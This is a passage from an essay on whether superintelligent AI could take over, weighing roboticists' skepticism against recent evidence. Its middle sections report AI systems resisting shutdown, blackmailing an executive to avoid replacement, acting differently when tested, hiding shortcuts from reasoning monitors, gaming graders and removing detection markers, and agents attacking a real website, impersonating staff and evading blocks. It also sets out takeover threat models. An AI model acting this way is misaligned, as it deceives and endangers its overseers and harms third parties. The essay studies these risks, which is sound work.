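Richards and colleagues' stronger point is that AI depends on people for electricity, chips, raw materials and repairs. They think a superintelligence would recognize this and protect humanity, much as we have reason to protect the plants that produce our oxygen. They concede that this would change if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to power plants and chip factories. A superintelligence might then decide that humans were unnecessary or a drain on resources. They expect automation on that scale to take a long time because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, so their reassurance, like Brooks's, depends on hardware progress staying slow.

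Another reason a machine might leave us alone is that most resources are in space. Omohundro joked that a chess machine might try to build a spaceship to reach them. Schmidhuber emphasizes the same point, noting that nearly all the Sun's light misses the Earth. A superintelligence that could use the whole solar system might not need the Earth.

All these considerations can go into a single sum:

gain from pushing people aside = resources people use + damage they might do to the machine − cost of the conflict − value of what they supply

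The figures below are invented, but they show how the result could change as machines became more independent.

| Situation of the machine | Resources | Possible damage | Cost of conflict | Human supplies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on people for power and chips | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | −120 |
| Runs its own factories on Earth | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | +12 |
| Has settled far out in the solar system | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | −3 |

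Richards and colleagues describe the first row, and Schmidhuber describes the third. A machine built on Earth would probably have to pass through the second on its way to the third, because it would need factories before it had spaceships, and the nearest land, metal and power stations are the ones people are using. If it became independent of people only after it had left, or if conflict remained damaging to it throughout, there might be no dangerous period. Nobody knows how large the real numbers would be.

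Omohundro described one way a weaker machine could deter a stronger one from attacking. It could scramble its stored energy so that using it required a key only it held, and destroy the key if attacked. The stronger machine would then gain more by trading. People might find an equivalent defense, but they would have to prepare it while machines still depended on them.

The machine in the table is indifferent to people. If it placed a value of 15 on leaving them unharmed, the second row would become −3 and it would have no reason to push them aside. So a machine need not love humanity for people to be safe, but indifference protects them only until they are in its way.

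### Machines that learned from us

Large language models learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so much of what they learn is about human goals and motives. This makes them unlike both Brooks's unaware robots and Schmidhuber's distant superintelligences, and it goes some way toward the understanding of people that Brooks thought an evil machine would need. He also thought it would need intent, and a user can now supply something close to that by typing an instruction. An agent, which is a model that works through a task step by step with tools such as a web browser, will then pursue the stated goal for hours. Whether it really intends anything is debatable, but the owner of a website it breaks into is harmed either way.

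This is better than indifference in one way, because training can give a model something like the value of 15 in the table. But developers can reward only what a person or program judges to be good, so a model can raise its score by misleading the judge. Training also shares a limitation that Omohundro saw in evolution: it corrects the mistakes that come up during training and may leave others in place. In this respect a language model is closer to the bird at the bumper than to the perfectly rational machine.

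*Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 report by Palisade Research, describes an experiment close to Omohundro's chess example. Researchers gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for another. The models could edit the shutdown program, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100 runs, while the models they tested from Anthropic, Google and xAI obeyed every time.

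This is the behavior Omohundro predicted, but it does not prove his explanation. If training had rewarded o3 for finishing problems, it could have learned to work around obstacles without representing its own survival. The large effect of a single instruction fits this second explanation better than it fits a deep-seated drive. Other companies' models obeyed, so resistance to shutdown is evidently not inevitable in capable models.

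Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that the executive about to replace the model was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the blackmail almost disappeared.

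The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the 96 percent figure is not an estimate of how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone. The comparison between versions is more informative because it shows which circumstances produced the behavior. It counts against Harvey's view that machines have no motives that could matter. A defender could say that the models were imitating characters in the stories they had learned from, but the blackmail would be just as harmful to the executive who received it.

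Models can also behave differently when they conclude that they are being tested. In a variation on the experiment, Claude Opus 4 had to consider first whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being evaluated. A model's good behavior in a test may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

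### Gemini 4 Argon

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in Google's 2026 tests, which were built to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading.

More runs make a null result more convincing, but never conclusive. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, that is 0.3 percent, so a model that did a million similar tasks a day could fail about 3,000 times a day. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

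Developers also look for bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this can go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model Google released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words connected with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

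If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start, it would have left about 11 unmentioned in its reasoning. By the end it would have taken about 126 and left about 46 unmentioned. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty had mainly taught the model to stop writing about cheating. The model didn't need a wish to deceive, because it scored better when its reasoning looked clean. Cheng adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which makes a clean record less reassuring.

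A test by the safety company Trajectory Labs went further than its designers had planned. According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), the company told about 40 Gemini 4 Argon agents to get the official answers to certain problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and never to stop or give up. The problems did not exist, and Google's normal safeguards for outside developers were on.

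The agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrators' passwords and test records. Epoch's staff noticed and set up an "agent hotline" where the agents could message them. Over the next three hours the agents made 36,411 requests, more than three a second, and sent 487 messages. Some posed as Epoch employees, and others claimed to be engineers who needed the benchmark data. The agents also tried to insert commands into the website's database.

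Trajectory Labs told Epoch the next morning what had happened, and the two agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. Some agents worked out that it was a copy, looked up the real site's address and went back to it. When the researchers blocked that address, the agents switched to another. After another block, one agent read the site through an outside web-reading service. The agents also turned a store of software packages into a message board, where they shared ways around the restrictions.

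The task was as artificial as the blackmail scenario. An order never to give up on an impossible task encourages extreme behavior, and researchers would have to run the same agents without that order to measure its effect. One test with 40 agents is also weak evidence of how often ordinary users will see anything similar. But the website was real, and the agents that recognized the copy went looking for the original, so a belief that it was all an exercise does not fully explain their bad behavior.

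The agents attacked Epoch's website because they were looking for answers, and it was the obvious place to look. Brooks would find no evil in this, and the agents didn't need a grudge against Epoch or a fear of being switched off to do it. Harvey could fairly blame the people who wrote the instructions, but those people had asked for the answers to some math problems, and had to tell Epoch about the attack the next morning.

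## Can a machine without hands do great harm?

The agents that attacked Epoch AI's website did it entirely by sending requests over the internet. In his 2014 Robohub essay, Brooks wrote that a successfully malevolent AI would need both "dexterous hands and/or other tools that could out manipulate people" and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them. He expected each to be much harder than landing an aircraft on a branch.

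This claim is separate from Brooks's view that thinking needs a body, since a machine might think well on a server and still be unable to act on its conclusions. But the phrase "other tools" weakens the claim considerably. If a computer network or a bank account counts as a tool, his condition may well be true and still give little reassurance, because software can already use both.

Yampolskiy gives the standard reply that a machine with internet access could easily affect the world by hiring people, using digital money and controlling connected devices. In 2021 he could cite little evidence that a machine would be good at this. There is more evidence now, and it is stronger for some of these routes than for others.

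### Computer networks

In May 2017 a self-copying program called WannaCry locked computers around the world, and hospitals in England had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. People wrote and released it, but it spread without hands or any understanding of people. Software can therefore do serious harm without meeting either of Brooks's conditions.

WannaCry could only repeat the method its creators had given it. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on two OpenAI models that can work out their own approach. Both broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers had not planted a weakness for the models to find. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

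The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's staff might notice an intruder and shut it out. The test is better evidence of what the models can do than of how often they would succeed against active defenders. Defenders can also use such models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

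The missing safeguards matter more to the fear of criminals than to the fear of a runaway machine, because safeguards stop the public from misusing a model, but a developer may run its own copy without them. A test against a simulated target can still cause real harm. In 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organizations.

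### Persuasion

Brooks thought outwitting people would require a deep understanding of them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested something more modest: whether a chatbot can change people's political opinions more effectively than a campaign advertisement.

In August 2025, researchers recruited 12,988 people online. Some watched a 30- to 60-second video advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the policy with one of four chatbots instructed to argue for it, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Compared with the third group, the advertisement raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

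The chatbots also argued against a higher minimum wage and moved opinion by 13.6 points. The planned advertisement failed to display, so the researchers compared this shift with an estimate of 5.9 points based on an earlier study.

The chatbots had some advantages. A typical conversation included 614 words from the chatbot and 68 from the person, and reading it took longer than watching the advertisement. The participants had also signed up for a survey, whereas a voter can close the chat. The researchers asked for opinions immediately afterward, so these results do not show how long the change lasted.

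*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), helps explain what makes a chatbot persuasive. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual or using a larger model mattered less. The more effective methods worked by getting models to produce a lot of relevant information quickly, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

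The two studies disagree on whether instructing a model to use plenty of information makes it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found this the most effective of the strategies they compared. Chen and colleagues found that it had no overall benefit and made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

If tailoring adds little, a machine can influence people without understanding each of them deeply, which weakens Brooks's argument. But people lose nothing by changing their answer to a survey question about college fees. They would have far more reason to resist a machine that asked them to break the law or give up control of something important, and neither experiment tested a request like that.

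### Paying people

A machine that cannot persuade people to help might be able to hire them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill, location and price, and pay them for errands. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the company says more than 776,000 people have signed up. The tasks have been small and sometimes strange, such as checking whether a shop's address exists. According to Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more.

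In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined all 303 job listings visible on the site on February 20. Software had posted 99 of them through channels built for programs. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some listings sought help with fraud or impersonation, and the site apparently had no filter to stop them. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 listings, one of them wrongly.

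This is weaker evidence of machines hiring people than the website's name suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that people posted all 99 listings, since people can use the same channels. The listings drew a median of 29 applications each, but the site marked only 37 listings as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker as having filled the job. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of AI agents, cautions that researchers need to repeat the study on other platforms and over a longer period before anyone can say how common such abuse is.

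A worker on the site would also have trouble finding out who the employer was. The site labeled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that used the channels for programs. Workers see only their own task, not its purpose, so a person who would refuse to help a hostile machine might help one without knowing.

Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses, has also let them hire people for longer-term jobs. When its café needed a barista, the agent in charge advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). Another agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay.

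These agents have not managed well. The agent at the company's Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. It then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Luna eventually decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). By September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

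The mistake with the eggs partly supports Brooks's argument, because someone who had cooked would have been unlikely to make it. It also shows how a machine can get around its ignorance of the physical world by relying on people. The baristas did physical work for the agent and also told it what an oven does to an egg.

### Who would keep the power on?

A machine can evidently do some harm through each of these routes, and the harm through computer networks could be severe. Surviving without people would be much harder, because a machine that got rid of the people who maintain its power supply and chipmaking equipment would soon stop running. Power stations need fuel, inspections and spare parts, and crews have to repair power lines after storms. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and its engineers maintain them at customers'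 factories.

Even businesses that seem to have replaced workers still rely on them. Waymo's taxis have no driver, but people clean them and plug them in to charge. In his 2026 scorecard, Brooks describes an app called Honk, through which Waymo pays people about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door when a passenger has left it open and the car can't move.

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 percent more than the year before. Such robots can be durable. A Sawyer robot made by Brooks's former company had run for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break, when its owners shut it down in late 2025. But industrial robots mostly do a fixed set of jobs in places people have arranged for them, and they rely on people for installation and repair.

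Humanoid robots are meant to handle less orderly places. According to Brooks, as of January 2026 they had not demonstrated any practical work. They could not recharge themselves, and a person had to help them up when they fell. The companies' plans for putting them in homes all involved a person operating them remotely.

A machine would still depend on people even if robots could do most repairs, because a single essential repair that no robot can do may be enough to stop it. Suppose a data center and its power supply need 200 essential repairs a year. The table shows how long they would run, on average, before needing one that the robots couldn't do.

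| Share of repairs that robots can do | Average time until people are needed |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 18 days |
| 99 percent | 6 months |
| 99.9 percent | 5 years |
| 99.99 percent | 50 years |

The figure of 200 repairs is invented, and spare equipment would lengthen all these times. But robots that did 99 percent of the work, a great success for any robot company, would keep such a machine running for only about half a year.

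Lacking hands does little to stop a machine from causing severe harm, but it does mean the machine could not stay in control for long without human help or much better robots. The dependence that Richards and colleagues find reassuring would restrain only a machine that plans ahead and needs to keep running, not one whose task ends next week or one that misjudges how much it needs people. A machine can also do great damage without removing the workers it relies on.

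With human help, a machine without hands could take over and stay in control. Dictators don't repair power stations themselves; they pay or frighten others to get it done. A machine that controlled enough money, or enough of what people need, might do the same. Its need for workers would probably rule out human extinction while that need lasted, but people could still lose control of their future.

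The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that a machine could keep people working for it long-term. A dictator depends on police and officials who expect to benefit from his rule, while Luna's two employees have a contract with Andon Labs. People who knew a hostile machine was relying on them could refuse to work, and banks could freeze its money. A machine would therefore have a strong reason to hide its role or make itself useful, at least until robots could replace the workers.

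### How soon could robots do the work?

Brooks expects robots to remain much clumsier than people beyond 2036, but he cites the head of a humanoid robot company who says humanoid robots will be in 10 percent of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes. Even if 10,000 homes already had one at the start of 2026, the number would have to more than quadruple every year for five years, whereas launches of the Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38 percent a year.

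Neither forecast directly estimates how long machines will need people. Power stations could still need human crews even if ten percent of households owned a robot that folds towels. Brooks's prediction is about robots matching human hands, which may not be necessary to replace people. He expects successful future robots to have wheels, suction cups and one to three arms, with different designs for different jobs. Engineers could also redesign a power station so that simpler robots could maintain it, much as they arrange car factories to suit robots.

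Nobody knows how many robots a machine would need before it could do without people. If the answer were 100 million, and the number of industrial robots kept growing at 9 percent a year from its 2024 level, getting there would take about 36 years. At the Falcon 9's growth rate, it would take less than ten. Both calculations assume robots good enough to replace people, which today's are not.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes a faster route, in which superintelligent AI directs the conversion of existing factories to robot production. It compares this to the Second World War, when car companies switched to making aircraft and tanks. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in April 1941, and by 1944 the plant was producing about one bomber an hour. So a determined government can transform an industry in about three years. But Willow Run employed some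 40,000 people at its peak, and a machine repeating this would need at least as much human cooperation until its first robots could build the rest.

How much superintelligence would speed up progress in robotics depends on what is holding robots back. If the main problem is software, a machine that solved it could improve millions of existing robots with an update. If Brooks is right that robots also need new kinds of hands and sensors, the machine could speed up designing them much more than manufacturing and installing them.

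People may automate physical work long before any machine prompts them to. Companies already have good commercial reasons to automate mines, warehouses and power stations, and each job they automate is one that a machine would no longer need people to do.

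## Did others in these fields agree?

Many roboticists agreed with Brooks, although few shared his whole argument. Very few researchers agreed with Schmidhuber. Others who work on curiosity have mostly written about different dangers, and some treat curiosity itself as a danger. Several people with long careers in robotics or the study of embodiment thought machines might well overtake us, and one looked forward to it.

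### Roboticists who doubted it

The British roboticist Alan Winfield thought the singularity was getting undeserved attention. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), he asked readers to imagine that somebody might invent faster-than-light travel within a century. If he then described everything that could go wrong with it, he argued, they would want to stop all such research and would forget about climate change.

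This is a fair warning against being carried away by a vivid story. But faster-than-light travel would break the known laws of physics, while no known law rules out a machine more intelligent than a person. Companies were also spending heavily on AI by 2014, and nobody was building faster-than-light engines.

Winfield was blunter three years later in *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (Robohub, 2017), his opening statement at a British Academy debate, where he called an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy". He worried more about the unintelligent programs that were already deciding loan applications, and about who would get the wealth that robots created. He proposed ordinary safety engineering, like that used for washing machines and aircraft. He was also leading work on a transparency standard, based on the principle that people should always be able to find out why a robot made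 a decision. Being able to find out why would be just as useful with a superintelligence, and nobody can yet do it reliably for a large language model.

Two professors at the University of Sheffield agreed with him. Tony Prescott published an article in 2015 titled *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind*. He had argued in a 2013 conference paper that people absorb machines into their own thinking, so human intelligence rises along with AI, much as Brooks had hoped it would. Noel Sharkey responded to the 2023 public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, he said that AI poses many dangers, such as inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing and job interviews, but "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". His claim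 about evidence was easier to defend then than it is now, because researchers have since watched models sabotage a shutdown program and attack a real website.

The position of Rolf Pfeifer of the University of Zurich, one of the best-known advocates of embodiment, is harder to determine. He liked to demonstrate his view by standing on one leg and letting the other swing. The leg moves forward almost by itself, and the brain only adjusts the stiffness of the muscles when the foot lands. A newspaper profile by Luchetta (2014) describes him as unafraid of technological progress and ready to buy a self-driving car at once. He was frightened by the surveillance state and the power of Google, which had been buying robotics companies. Those fears concern who controls the machines, so they reveal little about whether he thought machines could escape control.

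There is even less evidence of Luc Steels's view. Pfeifer saw his first robots and met Brooks at Steels's laboratory in Brussels in 1991. Steels later helped write the *Barcelona Declaration* of 2017, which sets out six concerns about AI, including reliability, accountability and the limits of machine autonomy, but not superintelligence. He doesn't seem to have published a view on superintelligence elsewhere. Neither he nor Pfeifer should count as a supporter of Brooks on this question.

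### Many intelligences, or none

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who put the robot dog on the play mat, objects to the idea of general intelligence itself. In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), he says that artificial general intelligence is a concept for something that does not exist. There is no natural scale on which to rank ants, dogs and people, because they solve different problems, and people are very bad at some of the problems that ants solve.

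He may be right about the scale, but the fear of superintelligence doesn't depend on one. A machine would only have to be better than people at things people do, such as planning, persuading and writing software. It could be worse at other things, just as the people who exterminated Britain's wolves had a much poorer sense of smell than the wolves.

Oudeyer also disagrees with Brooks about bodies. He thinks human language depends heavily on the human body, but that whether intelligence needs a body depends on the problems an organism or machine has to solve. In his view, human surroundings are distinctive because culture keeps changing them, so a machine has to keep learning new rules to be intelligent among people.

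In *Generative AI as cultural transmission technology*, Oudeyer (2025) admits that most scientists in the field had not foreseen how fast language models would improve. He accepts that the models can solve exam problems they have never seen, which he considers a fairly powerful form of generalization. But he describes them as models of culture, which compress what people have written and pass it on. His main worries are misinformation, prejudice and uniform thinking. He adds that any technique for giving a model good values would also help a government or company that wanted to control what people believe, a point safety researchers rarely emphasize.

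The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), where she and three co-authors call the whole debate about models as intelligent agents misconceived. They compare the models to writing, printing and markets, which also let people use what others have learned. In an earlier study, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik asked children and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, the more obvious tool, and a teapot with a round base that could be traced. Most children picked the useful object, but the 2023 models did so less often.

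Gopnik's comparison of models to cultural technologies such as libraries explains a lot about where a model's knowledge comes from. It is less helpful once engineers connect the model to a web browser and tell it to pursue a goal for hours, because the model then takes actions, which a library does not. For example, agents built on such models attacked Epoch AI's website.

### People who expected machines to overtake us

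Hans Moravec wrote the software for the slow robot cart that Brooks later compared with Stanford's driverless car. Moravec drew the same lesson from evolution as Brooks. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could already match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving.

Yet Moravec predicted in a 1995 essay, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, that robots would surpass humanity in mind and body in about fifty years. He granted that the best robots of the time had only "insectlike intelligence" and cost as much as houses. He expected progress to come through four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade. The first was due between 2000 and 2010, but the Roomba, which cleans floors, arrived instead.

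Hans Moravec did not expect people to stay in charge. In an interview quoted by Elon University, he described robots expanding through space and turning matter into thought, and added, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." According to the interview's headline, he wasn't worried, because the robots would love us. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he suggested that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new.

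Moravec therefore predicted much of what the Singularity Institute feared, but he welcomed it. No discovery in robotics can settle that difference, because it is about values. For anyone who would prefer humanity to last, his prediction supports taking the risk seriously. It is also awkward for Brooks, because Moravec had at least as much experience of slow, clumsy robots and accepted the same argument from evolution.

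Murray Shanahan, who wrote a book on embodiment and consciousness in 2010, was more cautious. In *The Technological Singularity* (2015), he argued that human-level AI was possible but difficult, and that superintelligence could follow very quickly. He presented superintelligence as both a threat to humanity's existence and an opportunity, and thought people should prepare by imagining both. He has since warned against saying that language models "believe" or "know" things. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), he and two colleagues proposed that a chatbot plays characters, but pointed out that a chatbot playing someone who wants to survive could do as much harm as a real person under threat. The blackmail experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 fit this description well.

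Daniel Wolpert, a neuroscientist who studies how the brain controls movement, said in the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts* that it was reasonable to be concerned that robots might one day outstrip human intelligence. Kevin Warwick, who built small mobile robots at the University of Reading, had gone much further in his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, warning that machines could come to dominate people.

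Jeff Clune came to the subject through machines that surprised him. He and his colleagues used a computer simulation to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. They assumed that some foot contact was necessary, but the software produced a gait in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

Clune works on open-ended learning, which tries to build systems that keep producing new behavior indefinitely, much as evolution does. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Joel Lehman describe a central tension in this work. Such a system is valuable because it comes up with things nobody predicted, which also makes it hard to control. If its designers restrict it enough to make it predictable, it will invent less.

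Clune also helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that edits its own code. In one experiment, the researchers asked it to stop reporting that it had used software tools when it hadn't. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false reports.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, make the same argument about the field as a whole, and count curiosity-driven learning among its methods. They argue that a system that constantly changes and builds on its own output is hard to predict and to keep aligned with human aims. A 2026 paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adds that such agents are hard to keep under effective control. This position is nearly the opposite of Schmidhuber's view that curiosity would make machines protective.

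*Position Paper* (2025) also argues that a generally intelligent agent will need autonomy, motives of its own and lifelong learning, even if its only purpose is to serve people, and that these features make it capable of dangerous behavior. Weng wanted his developmental robots to have all three. The paper adds that nobody should expect such an agent to be better aligned than a human.

### What the surveys found

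Individual statements can't show how common a view is. Four surveys have asked AI researchers how likely it is that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, usually giving human extinction as an example. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, ran the other three. Grace discusses the 2023 survey, the largest at the time, in the Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the largest survey of AI researchers*.

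| Year of survey | Replies | Response rate | Estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31 percent | 18 percent on average |
| 2016 | 352 | 21 percent | 5 percent (median) |
| 2022 | 738 | 17 percent | 5 percent (median) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15 percent | 5 percent (median) |

The average in the top row is high mainly because many respondents had attended conferences on general AI or its philosophy. The 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave an average of only 8 percent. A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

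People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. If everyone who ignored the 2023 survey would have put the chance below 10 percent, the share of all the researchers invited who put it at 10 percent or more would fall to about 6 to 8 percent. The true figure is probably well above that, but we can't tell from the survey how far above.

The last two surveys were taken before and after ChatGPT came out. Researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060 in the first and by 2047 in the second. Their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change, so a researcher can evidently change their mind about Brooks's estimate of "centuries" without becoming more afraid.

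None of these surveys reports roboticists separately, and the later ones drew their samples from machine learning and general AI publications, where roboticists are a minority. Toby Walsh separated them in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018). He asked 101 robotics experts and 200 other AI experts when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median roboticist gave this a 50% chance by 2065, and the median AI expert by 2061. Among 548 members of the public, the median was 2039.

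In Walsh's 2017 survey, roboticists were hardly more doubtful than their colleagues. Brooks was more doubtful than most roboticists. But Walsh asked about dates and jobs, not about losing control of AI, and nobody seems to have asked a large sample of roboticists about that.

### Why did they dismiss it?

Yampolskiy proposes several causes of skepticism that have little to do with the arguments. He thinks some skeptics have never read the literature on AI risk. Others, in his view, are experts in the wrong subject, just as someone who knows everything about cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. But experts on AI safety may also be poor judges of how soon anyone can build superintelligence.

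Some of the doubt came from experience of failed forecasts. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, the philosopher and computer scientist J. Mark Bishop is skeptical partly because earlier AI researchers announced so many breakthroughs that never came. He accepts that the widespread use of autonomous machines is an existential danger, but he doesn't accept that AI will make people redundant. Pfeifer had made a similar mistake to those earlier researchers. He went to Zurich in 1987 to build expert systems, and he told Luchetta that he and his colleagues had firmly believed that enough if-then rules could replace a medical diagnostician.

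Trusting forecasts less after this was sensible. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, starting with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organizers had hoped for significant progress in a single summer. But people would have seen decades without human-level AI whether it was ten years away or two hundred. Pfeifer's disappointment was good evidence against if-then rules but much weaker evidence about methods nobody had tried yet.

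Working with robots every day could have had a similar effect. In a video quoted by The Robot Report, Brooks said that AI systems didn't have the intentionality of even an insect, and added, "I wish they did." Someone who has spent thirty years trying to give machines desires will not easily believe that machines might acquire them by accident. But Walsh's results suggest that this effect was small among roboticists in general, and it clearly didn't affect Moravec. Clune's robots also failed to do what he intended, but because their behavior was too inventive, and he drew the opposite conclusion from Brooks.

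Roboticists could easily reject the version of the danger shown in films. Winfield recalls that a journalist called him in 2009 about a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on robot ethics. He and the journalist agreed it was a rather dull story about scientists behaving responsibly. The headline that Sunday was "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots", and he spent the next couple of days on the radio explaining that they did not. An experience like that would make it hard for anyone to take the subject seriously. But refuting the film version does not answer Omohundro's argument about a chess machine, which does not depend on the machine wanting to revolt.

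Money is the least convincing explanation. Yampolskiy quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and compares AI companies to tobacco companies. Brooks has had robots to sell. But a commercial interest can also lead people to exaggerate what a machine can do, since that may help to sell it. Hansruedi Früh, who founded the Swiss company F&P Robotics, told a trade journalist that he wouldn't trust the robots of the future because they could take over the world and possibly enslave people (Robotics and Automation News' *F&P Robotics boss says he wouldn't trust the thinking, feeling robots*).

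Even if one of these explanations were true of Brooks, it would not make him wrong. A motive matters most when people have to take somebody's word for something. Brooks gave little argument for "centuries", so a reader who trusts that figure is relying on his judgment and has reason to ask what might have influenced it. His motives matter less for his argument that meaning requires a body, because readers can examine that argument themselves.

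The same applies to people who warn about AI risk. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023) describes the AI safety camp, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as deeply invested in the idea that their creations have no limits. Inventors may well enjoy believing they have built something powerful enough to end the world. Safety institutes also raise money by describing dangers, and some companies that warn about AI also sell AI products.

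Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say that nobody can judge in good faith whether a skeptic has a hidden motive. They also deny that safety research is a scheme to collect money. They argue that there are few safety researchers, and that humanity would be better off if they all lost their jobs because safety had turned out to be easy. That is true, but people who sincerely hope to be proved wrong can still be slow to notice when they have been. What Hinton and Bengio have invested in also doesn't affect whether Omohundro's argument is correct.

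### Who has changed their mind since 2022?

The best-known researchers who came to take superintelligence risk seriously work on neural networks, not robotics or developmental learning. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He had thought machines were 30 to 50 years or more from overtaking people, but he no longer did. His main reason was that identical copies of a digital network can each learn something different and then share it all at once, while people pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing. In the same way, a thousand robots could each learn part of what a child learns growing up and share it with the rest.

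That July, Bengio told the US Senate that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, might be only a few years or a couple of decades away. According to the summary of an interview, *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*, reading more about the subject made him more concerned. This slightly supports Yampolskiy's complaint that skeptics don't know the literature, although people who are already worried are also more likely to read it.

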